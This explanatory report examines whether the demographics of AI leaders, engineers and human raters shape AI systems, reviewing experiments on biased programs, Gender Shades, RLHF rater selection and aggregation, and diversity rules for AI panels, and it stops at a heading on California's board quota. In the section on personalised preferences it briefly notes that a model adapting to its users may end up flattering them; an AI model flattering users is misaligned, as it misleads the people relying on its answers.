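Many observers think that leaders' gender and ethnicity have little effect on their choices. All leaders face investors who expect growth, competitors who gain from any delay, and the same legal limits. Leaders also tend to have attended the same few universities, lived near San Francisco and held valuable shares in their companies. On this view, replacing half the men with women from the same background would change decisions very little.

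Economists similarly argue that if parties must win over the same middle-ground voter, their policies will converge whoever leads them. Chattopadhyay and Duflo's results contradict this for village councils, but we can use their formula to see when the argument would hold for companies. Suppose release policies range from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (fastest), and market pressure alone would lead to 0.9. Suppose also that one leader prefers 0.8 and another prefers 0.6.

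| Leader's influence (α) | Policy under the less cautious leader | Policy under the more cautious leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The choice of leader hardly matters when market pressure dominates, but a more cautious leader makes a real difference when leaders have more freedom. That leader could be a man or a woman, so gender matters in this example only to the extent that it predicts caution, which it does imperfectly.

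The events at OpenAI support the argument from incentives. Employees expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out most of that value. Female and male employees both had this reason to want Altman back. Toner and McCauley, the two women who lost their board seats, later wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. That pressure would affect directors of any gender.

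Incentives still leave leaders some freedom. If Matsa and Miller are right, the Norwegian companies affected by the quota made fewer layoffs even though they faced the same markets as before. Matsa and Miller also cite research showing that individual managers bring their own styles to the companies they run. AI companies that compete for the same customers differ in how much they publish about their safety tests and in their rules for releasing models. Leaders also choose some of their incentives, for example by deciding whether to sell shares and to whom.

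Shared background and demography also partly overlap as explanations. Men are more likely to have founded a company and to have the contacts and wealth that come with it. A study that compares only women and men with equal wealth and the same schooling would therefore leave out one of the ways gender affects who leads, but it would still show whether a woman from the same social circle would decide differently.

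Better evidence would come from cases in which one influence changes and the others stay the same. If incentives matter most, the same leaders should make different decisions after their company goes public or a new law introduces fines. If it matters who sits on the board, decisions should change when the board's membership changes for reasons unrelated to the company's strategy. European Union rules that required large listed companies to have gender-balanced boards by mid-2026 could test this, because some companies had to add women and others already had enough. The results would apply more to companies that use AI than to those that build it, since few leading developers are listed in Europe.

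Companies could also learn from their own records, such as board minutes that show who first raised a harm, whether it became a formal risk and who got the money to work on it. Google could compare how its reviewers treated late papers by women and by men, and how they treated papers that did and did not criticise its products. The commercial explanation of Gebru's departure would look stronger if reviewers were harsher on critical papers whoever wrote them, and incomplete if they were harsher on women or Black authors whose papers were equally late and critical.

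## Do diverse teams build less biased AI systems?

In the largest experiment on who writes biased AI programs, the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased ones. But men's programs tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so averaging a man's program with a woman's predicted better than averaging two men's. People who say that diverse teams build less biased systems may mean any of these claims:

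- Engineers from under-represented groups write less biased programs.
- Members of a mixed team make different mistakes, so their combined work contains fewer.
- Mixed teams notice problems that uniform teams miss.

The experiment covers engineers' own programs and the mistakes they share. The evidence on noticing problems comes mostly from historical cases, interviews and one small experiment with students.

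### What 400 engineers built

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then ran the program on 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The scores came from an OECD survey that tests the skills of representative samples of adults, so the researchers knew how well everyone had done. Hiring records, by contrast, cover only the performance of people who were hired.

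The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

- biased training data (the control group)
- representative training data
- biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- biased data, the reminder and a short paper, free of jargon, on correcting for unrepresentative samples

The experiment also varied the rewards for accuracy within each condition. The students did the task as graded homework, so their pass marks and the amount of extra credit they could earn differed.

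The biased data did not represent the whole population. According to the registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), the selection worked against women. If women and men have the same average maths score but the data leave out many high-scoring women, a program trained on the data will learn that women do worse at maths and will underestimate the scores of women outside the data.

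The researchers compared the predictions with people's real scores. They also ran an audit in which the programs assessed applicants who were identical except for their gender. If the prediction changes with gender, the program is using gender directly. This kind of audit misses indirect bias, which a comparison with real scores can reveal. For example, a program that doesn't use gender but marks people down too heavily for part-time work would pass the audit, even though it would underestimate women's scores if women work part-time more often.

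Cowgill and colleagues found that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link men with careers and women with family.

These results are evidence against a large difference between women and men, but they can't rule out a small one. About 116 of the engineers (29%) were women and 284 were men. A comparison of groups this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations but could easily miss one of 0.1.

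The evidence on ethnicity is much weaker. Half of the engineers were East Asian, 28% were white, 15% were Indian, and only about 5%, or 20 people, were Black or Latino. A comparison between those 20 and everyone else would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether Black and Latino engineers write less biased code.

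### Mistakes that engineers share

Two programs written by men were more likely to make the same errors. Women's programs were equally accurate but made different errors, so averaging programs across genders was more accurate than averaging two men's programs, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. The published summary reports this gain but not its size.

The technology news site VentureBeat first misreported this finding as showing that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and article. The corrected version says that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but that is not quite right either, because averaging two programs that make the same error leaves the error in place without making it worse.

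Averaging also keeps any bias that both programs learned from the same skewed data. Cowgill and colleagues report that averaging across gender improved the predictions, but not that it made them fairer.

The researchers also calculated the team effects, by combining the predictions of engineers who had worked alone. Members of a real team usually write one program together, and they may talk each other out of mistakes or all adopt the most senior person's design. The combined predictions are therefore a good guide to what happens when a company averages separately built models, but a poor guide to what happens when a team builds one together.

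A company may also be able to get varied errors without changing its staff, since one engineer can train several models with different methods or different samples of the data and average the results. The experiment did not compare this with averaging across gender, so it doesn't show which works better.

The public part of the registered plan includes a comparison of male programmers with others, but no test of whether their errors were correlated. The result on shared errors is therefore more exploratory, and more likely to be due to chance, than the result on individual bias. Cowgill and colleagues reported the full results in a June 2020 working paper, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

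### Whether the results apply to companies

Most of the engineers were students or recent graduates from a machine-learning course at a large university. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, although 31% had worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The others were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years of experience. The plan was to recruit 200 freelancers, but only 60 took part. The paper gives their share of the participants as 20%, but 60 out of 400 is 15%.

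Inexperienced engineers may rely more on the data they receive, while senior ones may be better at spotting a skewed sample. If so, differences between engineers would matter more in a company than they did in the experiment. But senior engineers may also have learned the same professional habits, which would make women's and men's work more alike.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers had already chosen what to predict, how to measure it and which data to use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Algorithmic Bias* cites an influential analysis in which the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst traced discrimination to such choices. In one well-known case, an American program selected patients for extra medical care by using their predicted future costs as a measure of how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the program underestimated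 how much care Black patients needed, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

An engineer in the experiment could not have made or prevented that mistake. The finding that biased data caused most of the bias is strong evidence about what happens after someone has supplied the data, but much weaker evidence that the people on a team don't matter, because in a company someone on the team often decides which data to collect. Johnson points out in *Algorithmic Bias* that machine-learning programs often inherit social patterns from their training data without programmers trying to put them there. Engineers can therefore produce a biased system without holding biased views, by accepting the data that are easiest to get.

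### Gender Shades and who checks

The most famous case of researchers noticing such a problem is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, had found as a graduate student at MIT that face-detection software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female.

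Existing collections of test photographs would have hidden the problem, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, then calculated separate error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time. Error rates were at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for women with darker skin.

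The companies released new versions within about seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies' engineering teams can't have changed much in that time, so largely the same people who had built the products improved them once they knew about the fault. This suggests the main obstacle was that nobody had checked, or that nobody with enough influence had cared about the result.

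*Gender Shades* fits the idea that people notice problems that affect them, but it is a single case. Other researchers had looked for similar gaps without a personal experience to prompt them. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues compared six face-recognition algorithms, which match photographs of the same person, and found that the commercial ones were consistently less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Buolamwini and Gebru also tested products as outside auditors, so their work supports independent testing by people from varied backgrounds at least as much as it supports diverse development teams.

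In 2019 the US standards agency NIST reported that many face-recognition algorithms wrongly matched two different people much more often when both were East Asian than when both were white. Some algorithms developed in China did not have this fault. Chinese developers may have been more likely to test their products on East Asian faces, but they probably also trained them on more East Asian faces. NIST's results can't separate the influence of the developers from that of the training data, though they suggest that developers build products that work well for the people around them.

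### Choosing what to invent

People's backgrounds may affect which products they think of making and which faults they notice. Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson tested this in *Who do we invent for?* (2021), using the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than patents by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference held over decades and across areas of research.

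The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of the patents from all-male teams focused on women's health, 13.5% of those from all-female teams would, so most patents by women would still be about something else. But over hundreds of thousands of patents, the difference is large. Koning and colleagues estimate that thousands of inventions for women are missing because so few inventors were women.

The study is among the best evidence that the people who build things influence what they build, but it concerns medicine and measures topics rather than quality. An AI company with more women might be more likely to build a tool that detects endometriosis, a painful disease that mainly affects women, but its loan-screening software would not necessarily treat women more fairly. Women may also choose jobs where they can work on women's health. If so, hiring more women at a company that makes something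 else would change its products less than the patents suggest.

### What professionals say about diverse teams

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on accounts collected in June and July 2024 from 25 professionals at a large software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. Most gave interviews, and three answered in writing. They worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, simulations for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and a facial-recognition system that guides a device for applying lipstick.

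The professionals described six ways diversity helped. It brought more perspectives for finding bias, encouraged empathy with users, drew attention to discrimination, made decisions more inclusive, added expertise and acted as a general safeguard. These overlap a good deal, and the specific examples are more informative. One participant said that having someone from the deaf community on the sign-language project team "completely changed the way we worked". Another team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

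These examples are good evidence that a team member's experience can change a product, but they support including people who know the product's users more than they support demographic diversity in general. A deaf designer's experience is directly relevant to a sign-language translator but not to a simulation of an oil field. The company might also have learned some of this by paying deaf people to test early versions, although testers usually start after the team has made its main choices.

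A second study from 2026, de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola's *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, borrows an idea from software engineering, where a "code smell" is a sign that a program may have a deeper problem. A bias smell is a sign that a project may produce unfair results. The researchers identified six:

- simplifying the setting in which people will use the system
- training data with too few examples of some groups
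- measures of performance that hide poor results
- unsystematic testing
- overlooking differences among users
- a development team whose members are too alike

Only one of the six concerns who is on the team, and most of the others are things any competent engineer could check. One participant described a model that was 90% accurate but misclassified an entire class. That can happen if 90 of every 100 examples belong to one class and the model assigns every example to it. Reporting a separate error rate for each group, which is essentially what Buolamwini and Gebru did, would reveal the fault.

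The two studies draw on the same set of interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. They cover the same four projects in the same five weeks, and their tables of participants are identical. The study of bias smells also uses observations of two of the company's internal chat groups and some testing documents, but the interviews are its main evidence.

### Why interviews can't measure the effect

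Professionals' accounts can't show how much diversity reduces bias, because nobody in the interviews had watched a homogeneous team build the same product for comparison. Participants who said that an all-white team might miss racial bias were making a prediction, probably one they had heard many times before. It may well be right, but their agreement doesn't confirm it.

Interviews can also overstate the benefits of diversity, because people can remember a colleague spotting a problem but not a problem that everyone missed. If a mixed team and a uniform team each found 10 of the 30 faults in a system, members of the mixed team might credit their diversity for some of the 10, and neither team would know about the other 20. Interviews with both teams would then suggest that diversity helped, even though it made no difference to the number of faults found.

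De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. The interviewers knew who the participants were and asked them about bias and fairness, and nobody reported conflict or any other drawback of diversity. Other research on software teams has found such drawbacks, so the participants may have given the answers that seemed most acceptable. The researchers also deliberately invited people from under-represented groups, which was a sensible way to find a range of experiences but makes the sample unsuitable for estimating how common those experiences are.

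### A test with student pairs

A better test would give many teams the same task and count the problems they notice. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind, with 54 software engineering students in 27 random pairs. Each pair rated 24 proposed features for a bank's AI loan-approval system. Eight would make the system fairer, eight had nothing to do with fairness, and eight could make it discriminate, such as one that would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

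This study covers the stage that the maths experiment left out, when a team decides what a system should do. After the task, the students privately answered questions about themselves. The researchers compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 in which neither did.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
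| Discriminatory features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of both (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

These numbers do not fully support the study's title. LGBTQ-diverse pairs were better at rejecting discriminatory features, but the other pairs were better at supporting fair ones. The overall gap is 0.42 decisions out of 16, or five or six decisions across the 13 diverse pairs. The researchers did not test for statistical significance because the sample was too small. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 400 pairs of each kind if pairs' totals typically varied by about 2 points.

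Magalhães and colleagues also report that the LGBTQ-diverse pairs made slightly fewer serious mistakes (2.15 against 2.29), where a serious mistake is giving top priority to a discriminatory feature or rejecting a fair one. But recalculating from the study's other figures, assuming every pair rated every feature, gives 2.23 and 2.21, which is almost no difference. By the same calculation, both groups gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 discriminatory features per pair. The diverse pairs more often rejected a doubtful feature outright, while the others more often gave it a middling score.

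The researchers chose to sort the pairs by sexual orientation after seeing the students' answers, because this gave two groups of similar size. That is understandable with a small sample, but the groups may also have differed in gender, ethnicity or interest in the subject. In their written comments, the diverse pairs referred more often to inclusion, and the other pairs referred more often to profit and the project's goals. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of diversity, though its design is a useful model for a larger experiment.

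### How other remedies compare

A company that wants less biased systems can change its data, its instructions to engineers or its incentives, as well as its staff. The maths experiment tested several of these under the same conditions, while Román Almánzar and colleagues (2024) surveyed programmers' attitudes.

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Representative training data | Less bias, and engineers worked longer | Cowgill and colleagues |
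| Reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, with little change in bias | Cowgill and colleagues |
| Reminder and technical guidance | Less bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it | Cowgill and colleagues |
| Female or minority engineers | No evidence of less bias | Cowgill and colleagues |
| Averaging men's and women's programs | More accurate predictions | Cowgill and colleagues |
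| Text stressing programmers' responsibility | Stronger intention to correct bias | Román Almánzar and colleagues |

Better data had the clearest effect. About a third of its benefit came from engineers' behaviour, since those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to rewards. An extra hour of work improves a program more when the data are good, so these engineers had more reason to work longer. Rewards and better data therefore work best together, and a company that offers bonuses for accuracy but supplies poor data will probably get less for its money.

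Representative data are often expensive and sometimes don't exist. A bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid their loans but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Engineers then need statistical methods to correct for the missing data. The technical guidance in the experiment explained these methods, which worked for engineers who understood them. But most engineers did not follow the guidance, so the programs in that group were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Companies would probably do better to build the corrections into the software their engineers already use than to circulate a paper about them.

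A reminder is attractive because it takes almost no effort, though its effect on bias was small. It reduced variance, the random part of the programs' errors, but left a consistent error against women in place.

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts. One said leading experts agree that programmers share responsibility for bias in AI, and the other said experts agree that the responsibility lies with other people. Programmers who read that they shared responsibility scored 5.36 out of 7 on their intention to correct bias, compared with 4.72 for the other group.

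The text mainly affected programmers who were more accepting of inequality between social groups. Their average intention to correct bias was 5.02 if they had read that they were responsible and 3.71 if they had not. The text made almost no difference to programmers who favoured equality, who scored about 5.7 and 5.6. The effect did not differ by gender. Women in the sample favoured equality more than men did, so hiring more women might add people with a stronger intention to correct bias. But an employer could strengthen that intention more directly by making fairness part of everyone's job.

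These intentions are a poor guide to what programmers will do at work. The survey took five minutes, and the participants answered straight after reading what experts supposedly thought, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Programmers who intend to correct bias may also lack the skill to do it. Most engineers in the maths experiment failed to follow written guidance even though their rewards depended on accuracy, and those with less implicit bias did not write fairer code.

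Some of these remedies can also depend on who is on the team. Someone has to realise that a sample is unrepresentative before a company will pay for a better one, and the vitiligo case suggests that a varied team can help people notice. A company can also make the check routine, for example by requiring error rates for each group before every release, so that it doesn't depend on the right person noticing a problem. Someone still has to decide which groups to check, though. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at skin colour and gender together, a combination that the usual tests had left out.

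Warnings about bias can also lead companies to make worse choices. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, randomly assigned business managers to read different arguments about AI and fairness. Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI in favor of human decisions, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and engineers could have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with the company's existing practice had the opposite effect.

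## Does it matter whose ratings train AI models?

The choice of raters changes how a language model behaves, but the change was small in the most direct test. A rater is a person whose labels or preferences developers use to train or evaluate a model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. Switching from men's ratings to women's changed the models' answers less than half as much as switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating.

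### From a rating to a model's behaviour

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or polite. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters see several answers to the same question and choose the better one, or give each a score.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments for answers that nobody has rated.
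3. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher predicted scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers usually fit these numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model's best-fitting scores for A and B differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap reflects the raters' disagreement, but the third step can remove the disagreement from the language model's answers. A setting called β controls how strongly training holds the language model to its starting behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, full training would make the odds of A over B (7/3)^(1/β). With β = 1, the model gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives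 B.

Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is based on the same odds that one answer will be preferred to another, so it can also erase disagreement among raters.

As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a choice between two answers also doesn't record why the rater preferred one, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of personal taste or the public good.

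### Where rules override raters

Raters usually work from written instructions. If these require the model to refuse requests for bomb-making advice, raters of any background who follow them will choose the refusal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such instructions for cases where being helpful conflicts with being safe. Raters' own views matter most on questions the instructions leave open, such as whether a joke is insulting.

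Developers can also narrow the range of views by choosing raters who agree with each other. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected raters who agreed with each other at a high rate (76%). If a pool always splits into the same 70% majority and 30% minority, each person in the majority agrees with about 70% of the others and each person in the minority with about 30%. A cutoff of 50% agreement would remove the whole minority.

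In other cases an AI model does the comparing. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model judges answers against written principles, so the authors of the principles have more influence than any rater. (Some developers have asked the public to help write them.)

Raters can also only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found much less variety in the models' preferences than in the people's. If both answers express the same outlook, a more varied group of raters will make little difference.

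### Who the raters are

The best descriptions of raters are several years old, and they show that two leading developers relied on very different people at about the same time. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the people who rated answers for Anthropic in 2022 all lived in the United States. They were 68% white and about equally split between women and men, and more than 70% had a bachelor's or master's degree. OpenAI surveyed its contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and about half of the 19 who replied described themselves as Southeast Asian.

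Much of the work takes place in poorer countries. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, describes millions of data workers concentrated in the global South, many without written contracts. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on underpaid workers in Kenya who train AI. These workers also label images and moderate content, so the accounts don't show how many people rate chatbot answers. A newer group of raters is better educated and includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

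The labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Full-time work at $15 an hour would pay $31,200 a year, still well below the $51,000 median for newly hired annotators in LinkedIn's data. A union's survey may attract the worst-paid workers, while LinkedIn probably misses many people who do this work on the side.

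Working conditions can affect the ratings as well as the raters. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for, and more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Hurried raters of any background may just pick the longer answer.

Developers now disclose very little about whose ratings train their models. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic says only that it works with several platforms that hire and manage data workers for Claude 3 and Claude 4. *Data work is too secretive*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Amazon has 18 suppliers of data work, so developers themselves may not know who their raters are.

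The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers each year on what they disclose, has included questions about wages for data work. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions, including new ones introduced in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

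Academic researchers do somewhat better at describing their raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers gave some account of how researchers recruited raters for about 90% of the rating tasks, but reported the raters' language skills for only 24% and their training for 19%. They often left out pay and demographics too.

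### Training models on one group's ratings

Researchers knew before ChatGPT that raters' judgments vary with their identities and beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters, and raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The PRISM dataset (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, made such comparisons possible for chatbots by recording the ratings and backgrounds of 1,500 people from 75 countries.

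Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings they collected. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the questions concerned gender, and many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training.

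Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The abstract describes this as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. Ratings did not differ significantly by country, and toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between Black and white participants.

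The researchers tested 70 such differences and found seven that were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the seven were too clear to be explained by chance, but a gap on one measure usually did not appear on the others. People within the same group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

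Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven small open models separately on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Choice in training | Measure | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
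| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

The differences between groups were statistically significant, and the researchers found them consistent across the seven models. Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than white raters did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This could mean only that GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, rates emotional awareness more as white raters do. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this check is too small to rule out that explanation.

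These models were also much smaller than commercial ones and had no company rules added. The experiment is good evidence that a group's views can pass into a model, but it probably overstates how much those views would show in a finished product.

### What 2026 studies add

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a model trained on the preferences of a representative panel is better than one trained on the preferences of whoever signs up. They drew 145 of 1,394 PRISM raters by lottery, with quotas so that the panel resembled American adults in gender, ethnicity, age, education, employment, marital status and religion. They trained one model on the panel's preferences and another on those of all the raters. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers against 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn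 up. The panel's model beat the other 61.8% of the time.

Representativeness may explain only a little of this gain. In a third version, Sana and colleagues kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being in the panel. This is mathematically equivalent to averaging over every panel the lottery could draw, so it should have brought a similar gain, but it won only 52% of the time. The single panel may have been a lucky draw. The panel's model also went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone went through 57,750 about twice. Shorter training left the ranking unchanged, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

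Other studies found smaller or less regular differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday situations, and their choices were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgments of offensive content with those of different groups of raters. One small model's judgments were closest to those of men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and another's were closest to those of young men from the Arab cultural sphere. Together with Ali and colleagues' results, these studies suggest that raters' gender and ethnicity matter more for judging offensive content than for judging conduct, and that no single group's views dominate every model.

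### Combining raters who disagree

Even a perfectly representative group will disagree, so the developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Suppose 75 men and 25 women score two answers for toxicity, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic). Everyone gives answer B a 2. For answer A, 60 men and 10 women give a 1, while 15 men and 15 women find it deeply insulting and give it a 5. The raters therefore prefer A by 70 to 30.

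| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins, and the 30 objections vanish from the data |
| Unanimous cases only | The developer discards the comparison |
| Every preference kept | 70 comparisons favour A and 30 favour B |
| Average score | B wins, because A averages 2.2 and B 2.0 |
| Women and men weighted equally, then a vote | A wins by 60% to 40% |
| Separate models for women and men | Men's model prefers A, women's prefers B |

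Averaging ratings changes the winner because it counts how strongly people object. But it assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and it gives more influence to raters who exaggerate.

Weighting ratings so that women and men count equally would mostly change close results. In this example, women are three times as likely as men to prefer B (60% against 20%), yet A still wins under equal weighting. With the same 70 to 30 split, B would win under equal weighting only if more than 90% of men and fewer than 10% of women preferred A. Real differences between women and men are far smaller.

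Separate models for men and women satisfy 75 of the 100 raters, compared with 70 if everyone gets A. The gain is modest because 15 men and 10 women disagree with the majority of their own gender. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each person's preferences. That would avoid treating all women alike, but it requires more data about each user, and a model that adapts to its users may end up flattering them.

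Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling multiple ratings of the same answer, using real ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, a majority vote by 0.158, one randomly chosen rater by 0.146, and using only unanimous cases by 0.039. Keeping every rating gives the model more data to learn from, but averaging did almost as well with one label per answer, so the amount of data can't explain the whole advantage over the other methods. Majority voting probably did badly partly because each answer had only about three raters, choosing among five scores. They must often have given three different scores, and the researchers broke ties at random. A majority vote among 100 raters might do better.

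Keeping disagreement among raters is not always right. If raters disagree about a date or a drug dose, some of them are wrong, and the developer should check the facts. Sap and colleagues also found that some disagreement about toxicity comes from prejudice, so a method that keeps every view would keep the prejudice too.

Most of these alternatives remain research projects. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, widely available models did not yet use methods designed to preserve differing preferences, and a single model can reflect only a limited number of views.

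## What has been tried to widen who decides?

Rules on the makeup of boards and panels have changed who sits on them faster than anything else governments and companies have tried. But US courts have struck down the rules that applied to companies, and the federal government now treats many corporate hiring targets as illegal discrimination. Support networks and public consultation carry less legal risk, though they usually leave the same people making the final decisions.

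### Balance rules for public panels

The United Nations and the EU have different rules for balancing the membership of their AI panels. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Secretary-General proposed all 40 members at once and could therefore balance the list as a whole.

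The EU's gender rule, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), only breaks ties between equally qualified candidates, so its effect depends on how often ties occur. If 20 of the 60 appointments came down to a man and a woman of equal merit, drawing lots would give women about ten of those places, while the tie-break would give them all 20, raising their share of the panel by 17 percentage points. With four such ties, the gain would be about three points. The panel is about 42% women, but the Commission does not appear to have published the number of ties or of female applicants, so outsiders can't tell how much the rule contributed.

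The EU's Court of Justice has accepted tie-breaks in public hiring when selectors can still weigh each candidate's circumstances, but it has rejected rules that let a less qualified candidate get the job. Such tie-breaks therefore carry fairly low legal risk in Europe.

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee was too close to state institutions. Ukraine's complaint points to a weakness of regional balance. The selectors must give due consideration to governments' nominations, so an expert who adds a region's perspective may owe the seat partly to a government there.

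How much authority members gain depends on the panel's powers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warns that earlier international commitments have faltered for lack of accountability and enforcement, and the UN panel can only report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU panel needs the support of a third of its members to request information from a developer, and a majority to issue an alert about a systemic risk. The women on the panel could make a request by themselves, but the seven members from outside Europe could not. The AI Office can still refuse a request.

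### California's board quota

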